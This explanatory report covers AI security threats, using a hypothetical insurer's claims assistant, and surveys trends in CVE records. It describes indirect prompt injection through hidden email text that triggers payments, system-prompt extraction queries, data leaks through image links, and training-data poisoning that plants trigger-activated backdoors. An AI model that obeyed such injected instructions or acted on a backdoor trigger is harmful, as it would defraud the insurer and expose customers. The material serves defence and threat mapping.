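# The growing number of known vulnerabilities in AI systems, and how developers and deployers can map the threats

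## Vulnerabilities, threats and the parts of an AI system

An AI system is software in which a trained model does part of the work. The other parts include the data used to train the model, the programs that pass text to and from it, the databases it can search and the tools it can operate. An attacker can target the model or any other part, and the number of publicly known flaws rises every year. Developers can repair some of these flaws but can only make others harder to exploit, so the organisations that run AI systems protect them with several measures. To decide where to put those measures, they need a threat map, which is an organised record of the threats to a system, the evidence for each threat, the measures against it and who is responsible for those measures.

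A hypothetical insurer has an AI claims assistant built from common parts. The assistant reads customers' emails, searches a database of policies, drafts replies and can approve small payments by itself. A human claims handler releases the replies and decides on larger sums. The assistant uses a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a given text. The insurer rents the model from another company, which runs it on its own servers. Requests travel through a gateway, open-source software that forwards them to the model and holds the key to the insurer's account. The assistant is an agent because it uses tools and takes several steps without approval of each one.

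Suppose a customer's email contains a line in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to approve a £400 payment. If the assistant acts on that line, the system has a **vulnerability**, a flaw in a particular system that an attacker can use to cause harm. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) defines the term more broadly, as any conditions or behaviours that let someone break a security policy, and includes design decisions among the possible causes. That fits this case, because nobody at the insurer made a programming mistake and the flaw comes from connecting a model that acts on text to a mailbox that anyone can write to.

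The **threat** is the possible attack, described by who would carry it out, by what route and to what end. In this example, a fraudster would attack by email to get money. A stalker who wants another customer's address could exploit the same vulnerability, which would be a different threat. The **attack surface** is all the points at which an attacker can put something into the system or get something out of it. For the claims assistant, these are the mailbox, the gateway's network connection, the channel that delivers the gateway's updates, and the outgoing replies.

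**Risk** also takes into account likelihood and severity. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes it as a measure of how far an event threatens a system and how bad the outcome would be. If the insurer cuts the assistant's payment limit from £400 to £40, the vulnerability, the threat and the attack surface stay the same, but the risk falls. Other changes can sometimes reduce it to nothing. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, an open guide written by security practitioners, gives the example of an owner who worries only about leaks of company data and whose system cannot send data out. Hidden instructions are still possible in that system, but the owner does not need to treat the risk.

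A handler at the insurer checks each reply before it leaves, but the OWASP AI Exchange describes a leak that needs no sent message. A manipulated model writes into its output a link to an image on the attacker's server, with the sensitive data in the link's address. If the handler's screen loads the image when the draft opens, the data reach the attacker before the handler has checked the reply.

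### The claims assistant, part by part

| Part | Its job | Main class of attack | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Shaped the model's behaviour | Data poisoning | The model's developer |
| Model | Reads the emails and chooses the next step | Direct and indirect prompt injection, evasion, model extraction | The model's developer |
| Gateway | Forwards requests to the model | Supply-chain compromise, ordinary software flaws | Open-source maintainers write it; the insurer installs and updates it |
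| Policy database | Supplies customers' details | Data extraction | The insurer |
| Tools | Search, draft, pay | Indirect prompt injection that sets off a tool | The insurer |
| Credentials | Open the model account, the database and the payment system | Theft, through a software flaw or a compromised component | The insurer |
| Human approver | Releases replies, decides on larger payments | Misleading drafts and summaries, produced by indirect prompt injection | The insurer |

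Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. Developers gather text from so many websites that no single party controls it all. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The planted material can create a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) describe an image model that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign has a yellow square on it. Backdoors can survive later training, including safety training. An insurer that rents a model cannot inspect its weights (the numbers set during training) to look for them.

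Prompt injection misleads a model with instructions. It is direct when the attacker is the system's own user, and indirect when a third party hides the instructions in material that the model reads. The claims assistant's user is the handler, so a dishonest handler who types such instructions carries out a direct injection, and a customer who puts them in an email carries out an indirect one. If the insurer opened a chat window on its website, the same customer could type the same instructions there and be a direct attacker. The attacker's position determines both the type of injection and where the insurer can put a check.

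Evasion works with data instead of instructions. For example, a spammer adds harmless words to a message until the filter lets it through. A claimant could do something similar by learning which kinds of claim the assistant treats as routine and wording a false one to match. The likelihood of such an attack depends on what the person could gain. Insurance claimants sometimes have a reason to want a wrong answer, while a patient who submits a skin photograph for diagnosis (an example from the OWASP AI Exchange) usually does not.

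Extraction attacks retrieve what the system holds, which may be customers' records, passages from the training data, the model itself or the system prompt (the standing instructions the insurer gives the assistant). They can take very little skill. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers used a small fixed set of queries to recover more than 60 per cent of system prompts for certain pairs of model and dataset. One query asked the model to repeat all sentences in the conversation.

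A supply-chain compromise reaches the victim through a component, package, model or dataset that the victim takes from someone else. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package to the public index of Python software under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework. Under one common setting, the installer chose the public copy over the genuine one. According to Smith and Ingram, the package sent the attackers usernames, files from the user's home directory and environment variables, where many programs keep their keys. An attack on the gateway's components could therefore give an attacker the insurer's credentials.

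Ordinary software flaws are the kinds of errors in code or configuration that programs had long before AI. LangChain, a framework for connecting language models to data and tools, once had an arithmetic component that ran text as program code, so an attacker who could influence the text could run commands on the machine. The flaw has an entry in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public list that gives each disclosed software vulnerability an identifier. Smith and Ingram consider such conventional attacks often more practical than the mathematically sophisticated attacks on models that dominate the academic literature, provided that the attacker already has access to the system. In the insurer's case, access to the database is hard to get, while access to the mailbox is easy. Public catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS divide all these classes much more finely.

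### Why developers can patch code but only dampen learned behaviour

The LangChain flaw was in a specific piece of code. A programmer can find the call that runs the text, remove or restrict it, test the result and publish a new version, which removes the flaw for everyone who installs it. Some fixes are less complete. For example, the AI library Keras added a safe mode to protect against model files with hidden code, but it still loads the old, vulnerable code when a file comes from an earlier version, although an engineer can still identify the lines at fault.

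Nobody can point to the line of code that makes a model act on white text in an email. Musser and colleagues explain that the behaviour arises from the interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, and testers cannot try every possible input to find where it occurs. Patching may require expensive retraining, may make the model worse at its normal work, or may not be feasible at all. Musser and colleagues therefore expected organisations to leave systems with known flaws in operation more often, and to rely more on mitigation, which lowers the likelihood of an attack or the damage it does, than on remediation, which removes the flaw.

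That judgement came from a July 2022 workshop, before most of today's products existed, but later literature supports it. Vassilev and colleagues note that cryptographers can prove some methods secure under stated conditions, while widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and engineers adopt most defences because they appear to work. They also cite a theoretical finding that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. This implies that training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it leaves the model open to attack.

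Making attacks succeed less often can help customers a great deal while doing little to stop a persistent attacker. Suppose further training cuts the share of malicious emails that succeed from one in ten to one in a thousand. An attacker who sends a thousand of them, each with an independent chance of success, still gets at least one through with probability $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 per cent. A real attacker would do better than that by rewording the email after each failure. Repeated attempts don't help an attacker exploit a coding error that has been patched.

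### Why a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Web developers faced a similar problem decades ago. Many websites insert what a visitor types into a command in SQL, the language of databases, and an attacker who typed a fragment of SQL into a form could make the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never interprets the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C warned that the resemblance misleads security professionals, because prompt injection may never have a fix of this kind. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a program can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data, whereas natural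 language has no grammar that allows this.

The claims assistant's software joins the insurer's instructions, the customer's email and the database search results into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model computes a likely next token from that sequence, then another. The insurer can put markers around the email and tell the model to treat everything between them as information only. This helps, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says such labels are not a hard security boundary.

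Experiments suggest why the labels are weak. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), researchers wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text, which contained no instructions, in each of five role tags (including one for the user and one for the model's own reasoning) and measured how models internally represent who is speaking. Tags and writing style affected the same internal features, and when they conflicted, style had the stronger effect. A model can therefore give an email written like a system prompt some of the authority of a real one. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) had earlier reported that, across nine models, neither better prompts nor fine-tuning produced a model that reliably separated instructions from data and stayed useful. Those models are long out of date, but the 2026 experiments point the same way.

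Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that the problem lies in the architecture. A model turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers, and uses the same conversion for trusted and untrusted text. Imagine drawing one vector from inside the model and guessing which kind of text it came from, with even odds beforehand. The best possible guesser errs with probability

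$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 if the two populations of vectors are identical to 1 if they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.98 the guesser is still wrong once in a hundred draws.

It is unclear how much this proves. Overlap is certain for tokens as they enter the model, because the word "approve" has the same vector in the insurer's instructions as in the customer's email. But later layers take context into account, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there instead of deriving it. They separately argue that finite training cannot guarantee the same behaviour across an unlimited number of ways to encode the same request. Even if all of this holds, it rules out only perfect prevention, so a model that failed on one email in a billion would satisfy the theorem. The theorem's practical value lies more in its exemption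 for systems in which a program outside the model decides whether a tool may run.

Changes to the architecture may still narrow the gap. *ASIDE* (2025) introduces a design that rotates the vectors of data, so that a word has one vector as an instruction and another as data. Models built this way scored better on tests of separation, but they do not yet provide a firm boundary between the two. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that even a perfect boundary would not stop some attacks, since false data can do harm without containing an instruction. For example, a fraudster could write to the insurer in a customer's name and give a new bank account number, which is the kind of request the assistant is meant to handle.

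### The four functions in a chain of security measures

If the insurer can't rely on any single security measure, it has to put several on the same attack route. Together they form a chain of security measures, and harm follows only if all of them fail. How much protection each one adds depends largely on whether they fail on the same attacks. Each measure has one of four functions, and the email with the white text passes all four.

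Some measures help prevent prompt injection. The model's developer trains it to prioritize the insurer's instructions over anything in an email, and the insurer marks the email as data and strips out invisible text. David C advises against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can keep rephrasing, and is wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

Others **limit the damage**. These work best as fixed rules in ordinary code, which an attacker's wording cannot override. Examples are a cap on payments, a check that the money goes to the account on the policy, and a database search that returns only the sender's own records. David C passes on the principle that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. Applied strictly, this would stop the assistant from approving any payment based on an email, which is one of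 the jobs the insurer wanted it for. The insurer has to give up that feature or have separate code verify each payment. Human approval can also limit the damage, but a handler who sees only the assistant's summary of a claim is relying on the component that the attacker has manipulated.

To **detect** an attack, the insurer logs the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Failed calls deserve attention because an attacker usually needs several tries to get the wording right. Somebody must then **respond** by suspending payments, withdrawing the keys, blocking the sender and telling the model's developer. For agents, the OWASP AI Exchange lists prevention, control of the "blast radius" and observability. This section treats response as a separate step because logging an attack does not stop it.

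### What the developer can see and change, and what only the deployer can

A developer builds or trains a model or an AI component, and a deployer uses an AI system in its own products or operations. The insurer is a deployer that depends on at least two developers, the company that develops the model and the maintainers of the gateway. For this reason, the OWASP AI Exchange recommends recording responsibility for each component instead of giving the whole product one label.

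The model's developer can examine the training data, retrain the model, test it before release and protect the servers it runs on. Only the insurer can decide what the assistant may read, which tools it has, what the payment limit is and what the handler sees. The developer cannot know which of the insurer's customers is owed £40, so only the insurer can recognise a payment that makes no sense. These responsibilities depend on the arrangement. If the insurer downloaded a model and ran it on its own machines, it would become responsible for securing those machines and checking that the model file is genuine. If it trained the model further on old claims, it would also have to guard that data against poisoning.

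The two developers also differ in what they let the insurer check. Anyone can read the gateway's code or pay somebody to read it. Nobody can audit a model's weights this way, as Vassilev and colleagues observe, even if the developer publishes them, and with a hosted model the insurer never gets the weights. It has to ask for evidence, such as test results, and repeat its own tests whenever the developer changes the model, because an update can invalidate the old results. The OWASP AI Exchange notes that model providers are typically not very open about their security measures. If the insurer gets no clear answer, it can accept the risk, add its own protection or choose another provider.

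## Vulnerability records: what the growing counts measure

If a researcher finds that a specially written request makes the insurer's gateway return the keys it holds, that flaw can get an entry in CVE, because the gateway is a public product with version numbers. Every organisation that runs the gateway can then look the flaw up. The flaw that lets white text in an email set off a payment will probably never have an entry. The number of CVE records about AI has risen every year since 2020, but those records cover software like the gateway much better than models.

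### How a flaw becomes a record

The researcher reports the flaw to the gateway's maintainers, who check that it is real and work on a fix. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation that can assign identifiers, gives the flaw a number and publishes a short description. According to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset of CVE records since 2020, the CNA is typically the affected product's vendor or a security research organisation. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026) put the number of CNAs at more than 530 in August 2026. The non-profit MITRE manages the system, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA oversees it.

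People still do much of the work of turning discoveries into records, which limits how quickly records appear. Ben Edwards of Empirical Security made this point at a CVE Program forum in July (CVE Program, 2026). For example, Anthropic claimed that by 22 May 2026 its model Claude Mythos Preview had helped identify more than ten thousand bugs of high or critical severity. The entire CVE list grew by only 6,824 records in May, by Epoch AI's count. Each record counts towards the month it was published, so a flaw found years ago can add to this year's total.

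Most new records carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or more are critical. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, reproduce the formula from an older version of the system. For a flaw that does any damage at all, it is

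$$\text{score} = 1.176 \times (0.6\,I + 0.4\,E - 1.5)$$

where $I$ is the possible damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and $E$ is how easy the flaw is to exploit. A flaw with an $I$ of 6.4 and an $E$ of 10 scores 7.5, which is high. Newer versions use different formulas. Neither $I$ nor $E$ depends on what a particular organisation has connected to the software. The gateway flaw would get the same score at a company whose gateway holds the key to a test account and at one whose gateway holds the key to its main account.

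In the last step, enrichment, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards institute NIST, adds missing scores and machine-readable lists of the affected products. The insurer's scanning software needs these lists to match a record to the gateway version on its servers. But the NVD fully analysed only about 28 per cent of new CVEs in 2025, according to an analysis by the company Zafran cited by the security vendor Trend Micro (2026). NIST has reported a 263 per cent rise in submissions since 2020 and now prioritises records by risk instead of analysing every one. As a result, a flaw in the gateway could be public without showing up in the insurer's scan.

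### How the definition of "AI-related" changes the count

In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues counted 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025, up 34.6 per cent from 1,583 in 2024. They work for TrendAI, a brand of Trend Micro, which sells protection against such flaws. They filtered a CVE database by keyword, then used a language model to check the results and sort them into eight overlapping groups.

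The same dataset contains 40,844 CVEs of all kinds for 2024 and 48,164 for 2025, so the AI share rose from 3.9 to 4.4 per cent. The total number of CVEs grew by 17.9 per cent. At that rate, AI-related records would have reached about 1,870 in 2025. The general growth of the list therefore accounts for roughly half of the increase in AI records.

The total depends heavily on which records are included. Girnus and colleagues found 6,086 vulnerability records for 2018 to 2025, of which 3,127 concern graphics processors and other AI hardware, including Nvidia's drivers. Many people use those drivers to play games. A flaw in one of them matters to a company that trains models, but it would have been in the CVE list even if nobody had built a language model. Without the hardware group, the total is 2,959.

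Maugeri (2025) drew a narrower boundary in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, a study for the AISec workshop. He divided about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025 into three classes. "AI supply chain" covers traditional flaws in the software that AI products depend on, "adversarial AI" covers flaws that allow attacks such as evasion and poisoning (see the previous section), and "non-AI" covers everything else. His actor-critic classifier, in which one AI agent proposes a label and another criticises it, put 1.05 per cent of the CVEs in the supply-chain class and 0.52 per cent in the adversarial class.

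For the same years, the figures from Girnus and colleagues give an AI share of 3.3 per cent, about twice Maugeri's. Their list of all CVEs is also about 39,000 records longer, probably in part because Maugeri's study came out before the end of 2025. Without 2025, their share is still 2.8 per cent, so most of the difference must come from the definition or the classifier.

The security vendor Fluency Security used a much stricter rule, counting only CVEs in AI frameworks and their implementations and leaving out what it calls secondary tooling. It found four in 2024, all involving prompt injection.

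| Count | Years | What it includes | Records | Share of all CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency Security | 2024 | AI frameworks and their implementations | 4 | 0.01% |
| Maugeri, adversarial class | 2021–2025 | Flaws that allow attacks on models | about 670 | 0.52% |
| Maugeri, both AI classes | 2021–2025 | The same, plus traditional flaws in AI supply chains | about 2,000 | 1.57% |
| Girnus and colleagues, without hardware | 2018–2025 | AI software of all kinds | 2,959 | 1.3% |
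| Girnus and colleagues, full count | 2018–2025 | The same, plus graphics processors and drivers | 6,086 | 2.7% |
| Girnus and colleagues, full count | 2024 | As above | 1,583 | 3.9% |

For 2024, the largest count is almost 400 times the smallest, but both are correct because they measure different things. A company that runs its own models on its own hardware needs to know about the driver flaws. The insurer rents its model, so it can leave most of those flaws to the provider and monitor the software it installs itself.

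Foundjem and colleagues ran the broadest search. They searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, for machine-learning projects with more than 1,000 stars (a measure of popularity). In those projects they looked for issues, the posts in which users and developers discuss problems, that contained words such as "attack" or "vuln", and collected every CVE number they found there. This produced 897 CVEs from 94 projects. But an issue can mention a flaw in any program installed alongside the project. The components behind the most severe flaws in their sample include the Linux kernel, the encryption library OpenSSL and the text editor Vim. A flaw in Vim may be worth fixing on a machine that runs AI software, but it has very little to do with the security of AI.

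Automatic classification adds its own errors. Almost all CVEs have nothing to do with AI, so even a very accurate classifier can produce many false positives. In a set like Maugeri's, with about 126,000 non-AI records, a classifier that wrongly labelled one in 200 of them as AI-related would add 630 false positives, nearly as many records as in his whole adversarial class.

The published figures show signs of such errors. Girnus and colleagues count 102 CVEs in servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. They date 95 of these to 2025 and none to 2024. The other seven would have to be from 2023 or earlier, but Anthropic only introduced the protocol in November 2024. Either the classifier mislabelled them or the tables are inconsistent.

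Foundjem and colleagues tested their classifier, which sorts CVEs by type of threat, on 200 hand-labelled records. It reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.71, or 0.87 when GPT-4o reviewed the uncertain cases. That is good enough to show broad patterns, but individual labels remain doubtful. The paper describes one record, CVE-2024-3099, in three incompatible ways: as a problem with duplicate model names in the software MLflow, as a way to smuggle web requests past a server, and as a way to get text past a filter by using synonyms.

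### Four possible causes of growth

The number of new records in a year, $R$, is roughly the product of four things:

$$R = P \times d \times f \times c$$

The number of CVE records added in a year depends on the number of products, the average number of undiscovered flaws in each, the share of those flaws that somebody finds that year, and the share of those discoveries that get a record. If researchers go from finding 10 per cent of the flaws to 20 per cent, the count doubles, although no product has become less secure. Only a rise in the average number of undiscovered flaws per product means that the products are getting worse.

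**The growing amount of AI software** explains part of the increase in recorded vulnerabilities. Girnus and colleagues counted 419 vulnerabilities in language-model tools in 2024 and 756 in 2025, while their count for agents rose from 74 to 263. Hardly anyone used MCP servers in 2024, so few people could have reported flaws in them. The most common types of flaw are old ones, and developers of new AI tools often repeat mistakes that web developers made twenty years ago. Among the 664 AI-related records with a classified weakness, the most frequent is cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another person's browser, followed by code injection. MITRE has a category for general software weaknesses that appear in AI products.

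**More searching** can change the count just as much. In 2021, the number of AI-related CVEs jumped from 194 to 539, mainly because Google systematically audited its machine-learning framework TensorFlow. Girnus and colleagues therefore call this spike artificial. CVE records mostly reflect where researchers have looked, so the recent shift towards flaws in applications is weaker evidence than they suggest that attackers are following AI into production. The hacking competition Pwn2Own gave AI infrastructure its own category for the first time in 2025, and Girnus and colleagues themselves expect this to bring more discoveries.

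AI tools now do more and more of the searching for vulnerabilities. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) reports that Anthropic's models found 22 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148, and that a newer model found 271 old bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla published 176 CVEs in the first four months of 2026, up from 73 in the same months of 2025. Many of those bugs had presumably been in Firefox for years, so the higher count comes from better searching.

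**Clearing a backlog** raises the count without any new discovery. GitHub has been running a campaign to add CVE numbers to the many security advisories it published without them. Its CVEs rose from 785 in the first four months of 2025 to 4,313 in the same months of 2026. VulnCheck, which assigns numbers to flaws that no other CNA has claimed, went from 26 to 837. The Linux kernel project caused an earlier jump when it became a CNA in February 2024 and started assigning CVEs to thousands of bug fixes. According to Trend Micro, attackers have exploited about 0.02 per cent of the kernel's flaws.

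**Real insecurity** is the hardest cause to measure. Trend Micro argues that AI coding tools add bugs as they add code. This is plausible, but more code can mean more bugs in total even if each program is as secure as before. Yearly CVE totals can't show whether $d$ is rising. To find out, someone would have to search similar products from different years with the same effort.

### The surge of 2026

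In February 2026, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, forecast 43,757 CVEs for the year according to Gamblin, or 50,000 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). By the end of April the count was 46 per cent above Gamblin's figure. FIRST then raised its forecast to roughly 66,000, as APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported in July. The count passed that number in September and had reached 100,928 by 21 November.

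| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 21 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| All CVE records | 39,718 | 47,801 | 100,928 |
| Critical | 3,759 (9.5%) | 3,986 (8.3%) | 10,961 (10.9%) |
| High or critical | 17,567 (44%) | 19,605 (41%) | 51,492 (51%) |

The table adds up Epoch AI's monthly figures. Other sources give totals for 2025 that are a few hundred higher.

Gamblin, who also works on FIRST's forecasts, argued in May that the surge came mostly from a change in record-keeping. GitHub and VulnCheck together accounted for almost all of the excess, he wrote, and AI had discovered less than 1 per cent of the new CVEs. That explained January to April well, but the monthly count then tripled, from 5,650 in April to 17,004 in October. Gamblin's revised model had predicted 5,784 for October. GitHub's backlog of old advisories was already shrinking in spring, so it seems unlikely to explain all of the increase.

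AI-assisted searching is the more likely cause of the later growth. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave selected partners access to it to find flaws in their software, and OpenAI started a similar programme in May. At the CVE Program's forum in July, some participants described at least ten times as many reports as before. Madison Ficorilli of GitHub told a conference in August that the reports of the first four months had been full of "AI slop", but that the models had since improved and now produced mostly valid ones. The timing alone would not prove much, but the people who handle the reports agree that AI-assisted searching is the main reason for their extra work. None of this evidence shows exactly how much of the growth is due to AI.

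The share of flaws rated critical has also risen in 2026, although Trend Micro expected it to fall. Trend Micro cites Zafran's finding that the share fell from about 13 per cent in 2024 to 7 per cent in 2025. Epoch AI's data show a smaller fall in 2025, partly because Epoch AI uses the CNA's own score where there is one. In 2026 the share rose to 10.9 per cent, and the number of critical records has nearly tripled.

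Some of that rise may come from the scoring. Erick Galinkin of Nvidia warned the forum that AI-assisted reports can overstate severity, particularly if someone asks a model for a score without making it work through the criteria. A CNA with hundreds of reports waiting may not correct every score. The figures no longer support the claim that the growth consists mainly of trivial flaws, though they don't prove that the new flaws are more dangerous.

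There is no comparable count of AI-related CVEs for 2026. Girnus and colleagues predicted between 2,800 and 3,600 for the year. If AI-related CVEs had stayed at 4.4 per cent of all CVEs, there would already have been about 4,460 by 21 November. The true share could be lower, since much of the AI-assisted search for vulnerabilities targets browsers, operating systems and other old code.

### Flaws that never get a record

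CVE works best for flaws in a product that many organisations install and that the vendor can fix in a new version. But the claims assistant's weakness to hidden instructions arises from the combination of the model, the insurer's prompt and the connection to the mailbox. No other company has the same combination, so there is no affected version to list or fixed version to install. The flaw listed in a record for the model alone would be that it sometimes follows instructions in the text it processes, which is true of every language model.

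Flaws in hosted services may also go unrecorded. If the insurer's model provider found a flaw on its own servers, it could fix it overnight without any action by the insurer. Customers use CVE records to find out what to update, so the provider would have little practical reason to publish one. The insurer might never learn that its customers' emails had been exposed for a month.

Even a researcher who wants to report a flaw may have nowhere to send it. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36 per cent offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

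The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is a register made for AI and intended to fill part of the gap. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists it among several efforts that offer some guidance but are still incomplete or inconsistent. AI also lacks a widely accepted standard for classifying its weaknesses, so two people may report the same behaviour as different flaws.

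Maugeri's study suggests a similar gap within CVE. He matched the adversarial records to the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues and found that some categories of attack were underrepresented. Disclosure of flaws with adversarial implications has increased since 2024, but he concludes that the neglected categories need more research and more detailed reports. A category could be empty because the attack is rare in practice, or because nobody has thought of reporting it as a CVE.

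Coverage also varies by country and by type of software. Of 35 AI-related flaws that researchers submitted to Trend Micro's bug bounty programme, eight were in products of the Chinese company Tencent. Girnus and colleagues take this as a sign that Western databases may miss flaws in Chinese AI platforms, although 35 cases are too few to estimate how many. According to APNIC's summary, FIRST's forecasters expect databases to also miss flaws in programs that an AI writes on demand for a single task. If the insurer's staff asked a model for a small script to sort claims, a flaw in that script would affect only the insurer and would never enter a public list.

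### The KEV catalogue as a stricter signal

Nobody at the insurer could read 17,000 new records a month, and most of them concern software it doesn't have. Of the rest, the most urgent are flaws that attackers already use. CISA lists these in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which had 1,239 entries at the end of 2024 and 1,484 a year later, according to Trend Micro. Those 1,484 entries make up less than half of one per cent of all CVEs.

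The catalogue includes flaws in at least three AI components: Langflow, a tool for building applications and agents from language models; MONAI Label, which helps medical staff label images for training; and LiteLLM, a gateway like the insurer's. An insurer that used LiteLLM would have to check immediately whether its version was affected, whatever the severity score, and replace the keys if it was.

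KEV entries have grown more slowly than CVEs in 2026. CISA added about 186 in 2024 and 245 in 2025, and Trend Micro projected between 290 and 300 for 2026. That would be an increase of about a fifth in a year when the number of new CVEs more than doubled. Gamblin treated a CVE as actionable if it was in the KEV catalogue or had an estimated chance of exploitation above 10 per cent. He projected that only 0.6 per cent of new CVEs from GitHub and 0.7 per cent from VulnCheck, the two organisations behind the early surge, would be actionable for the rest of 2026.

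These figures support his view that more records do not mean proportionally more danger. But they lag, because a flaw enters the catalogue only after CISA has evidence that somebody has exploited it, and most of the CVEs from the autumn of 2026 have not been public for long. If attackers use AI tools to write exploits as quickly as researchers use them to find flaws, the number of KEV entries could still catch up.

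The catalogue also leaves out many flaws that attackers have used. Trend Micro reports observed exploitation of around 5 per cent of all published CVEs, about ten times the share in the catalogue. *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, from the security company Expel, covers more than 1,250 CVEs from 50 AI vendors and finds evidence of exploitation for 4.2 per cent, or roughly 50. The two companies used different methods, and Expel's figure includes risk factors as well as observed attacks. But the figures give no reason to think that attackers exploit recorded flaws in AI products more often than those in other software.

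The KEV catalogue is of almost no use for assessing the model itself. Every entry needs a CVE, so a prompt injection that had cost a hundred insurers money would still be missing if nobody had assigned it one. The insurer can use the catalogue to decide which software to update immediately, but the model's absence from it is not evidence that the model is safe.

CISA has also changed its deadlines for fixing the flaws in the catalogue. The standard deadline used to be 14 days, but in 2026 CISA replaced it with deadlines based on risk, which can be as short as three days. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's work on vulnerability response, told security managers in August that they need to be able to argue for never patching some flaws. With so many new records, an organisation that treats them all alike could spend its time on harmless bugs and fix the dangerous ones too late.

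### New powers for AI developers

By August 2026 the CVE Program had also given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary status as CNAs, which lets them assign identifiers to flaws that their models discover in certain software. Cerkovnik described this to Cybersecurity Dive's conference audience as a pilot the programme hopes to learn from. The arrangement could remove one queue between discovery and publication, but the maintainers of the affected software, many of them volunteers, will still have to check each report and write the fix.

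The trial will probably make the CVE counts grow faster. The insurer is less likely to learn more about its claims assistant from it, because the trial covers flaws that the companies' models find in software, and the assistant's most troublesome flaw is in how a model behaves.

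## Attack experiments: what can be made to fail under test

CVE has few records about the behaviour of models, so most public evidence about it comes from researchers who attack AI systems on purpose. Some poison a model's training data under controlled conditions, some offer prize money to anyone who can break an agent, and some look for a way into a single commercial product. The insurer can use their results to learn which attacks could work against its claims assistant. The results are much less useful for estimating how often anyone will try, and the reported percentages are easy to misread.

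### Poisoning with a fixed number of documents

Researchers assumed for a while that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a certain share of its training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Because larger models train on more data, this implied that the attack would become harder as models grew.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data, aiming to plant a simple backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

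The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is roughly how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and an increase of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

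The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 0.0035 per cent of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for a 13-billion-parameter one. If the attack had required 0.1 per cent, the attacker would have needed about 7,000 documents for the small model, 155,000 for the large one, and more for larger models. If the number stays constant, the attacker's work doesn't increase with model size, while the developer collects text from more places where somebody could plant it. One person could plausibly write and publish 250 web pages. But the experiments don't show that 250 documents would be enough for the largest commercial models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters.

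The pattern also held for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues continued training an existing open model with 6.9 billion parameters, teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. For the Llama model, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

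The fine-tuning results would matter to the insurer if it trained its model further on old claims, because adding more honest claims might not dilute the planted ones. However, the attacker in the experiment could write both the request and the answer that the model learned to give. A claimant writes only the email, and a claims handler makes the decision that goes with it, so the claimant would need an accomplice at the insurer or a long run of successful frauds.

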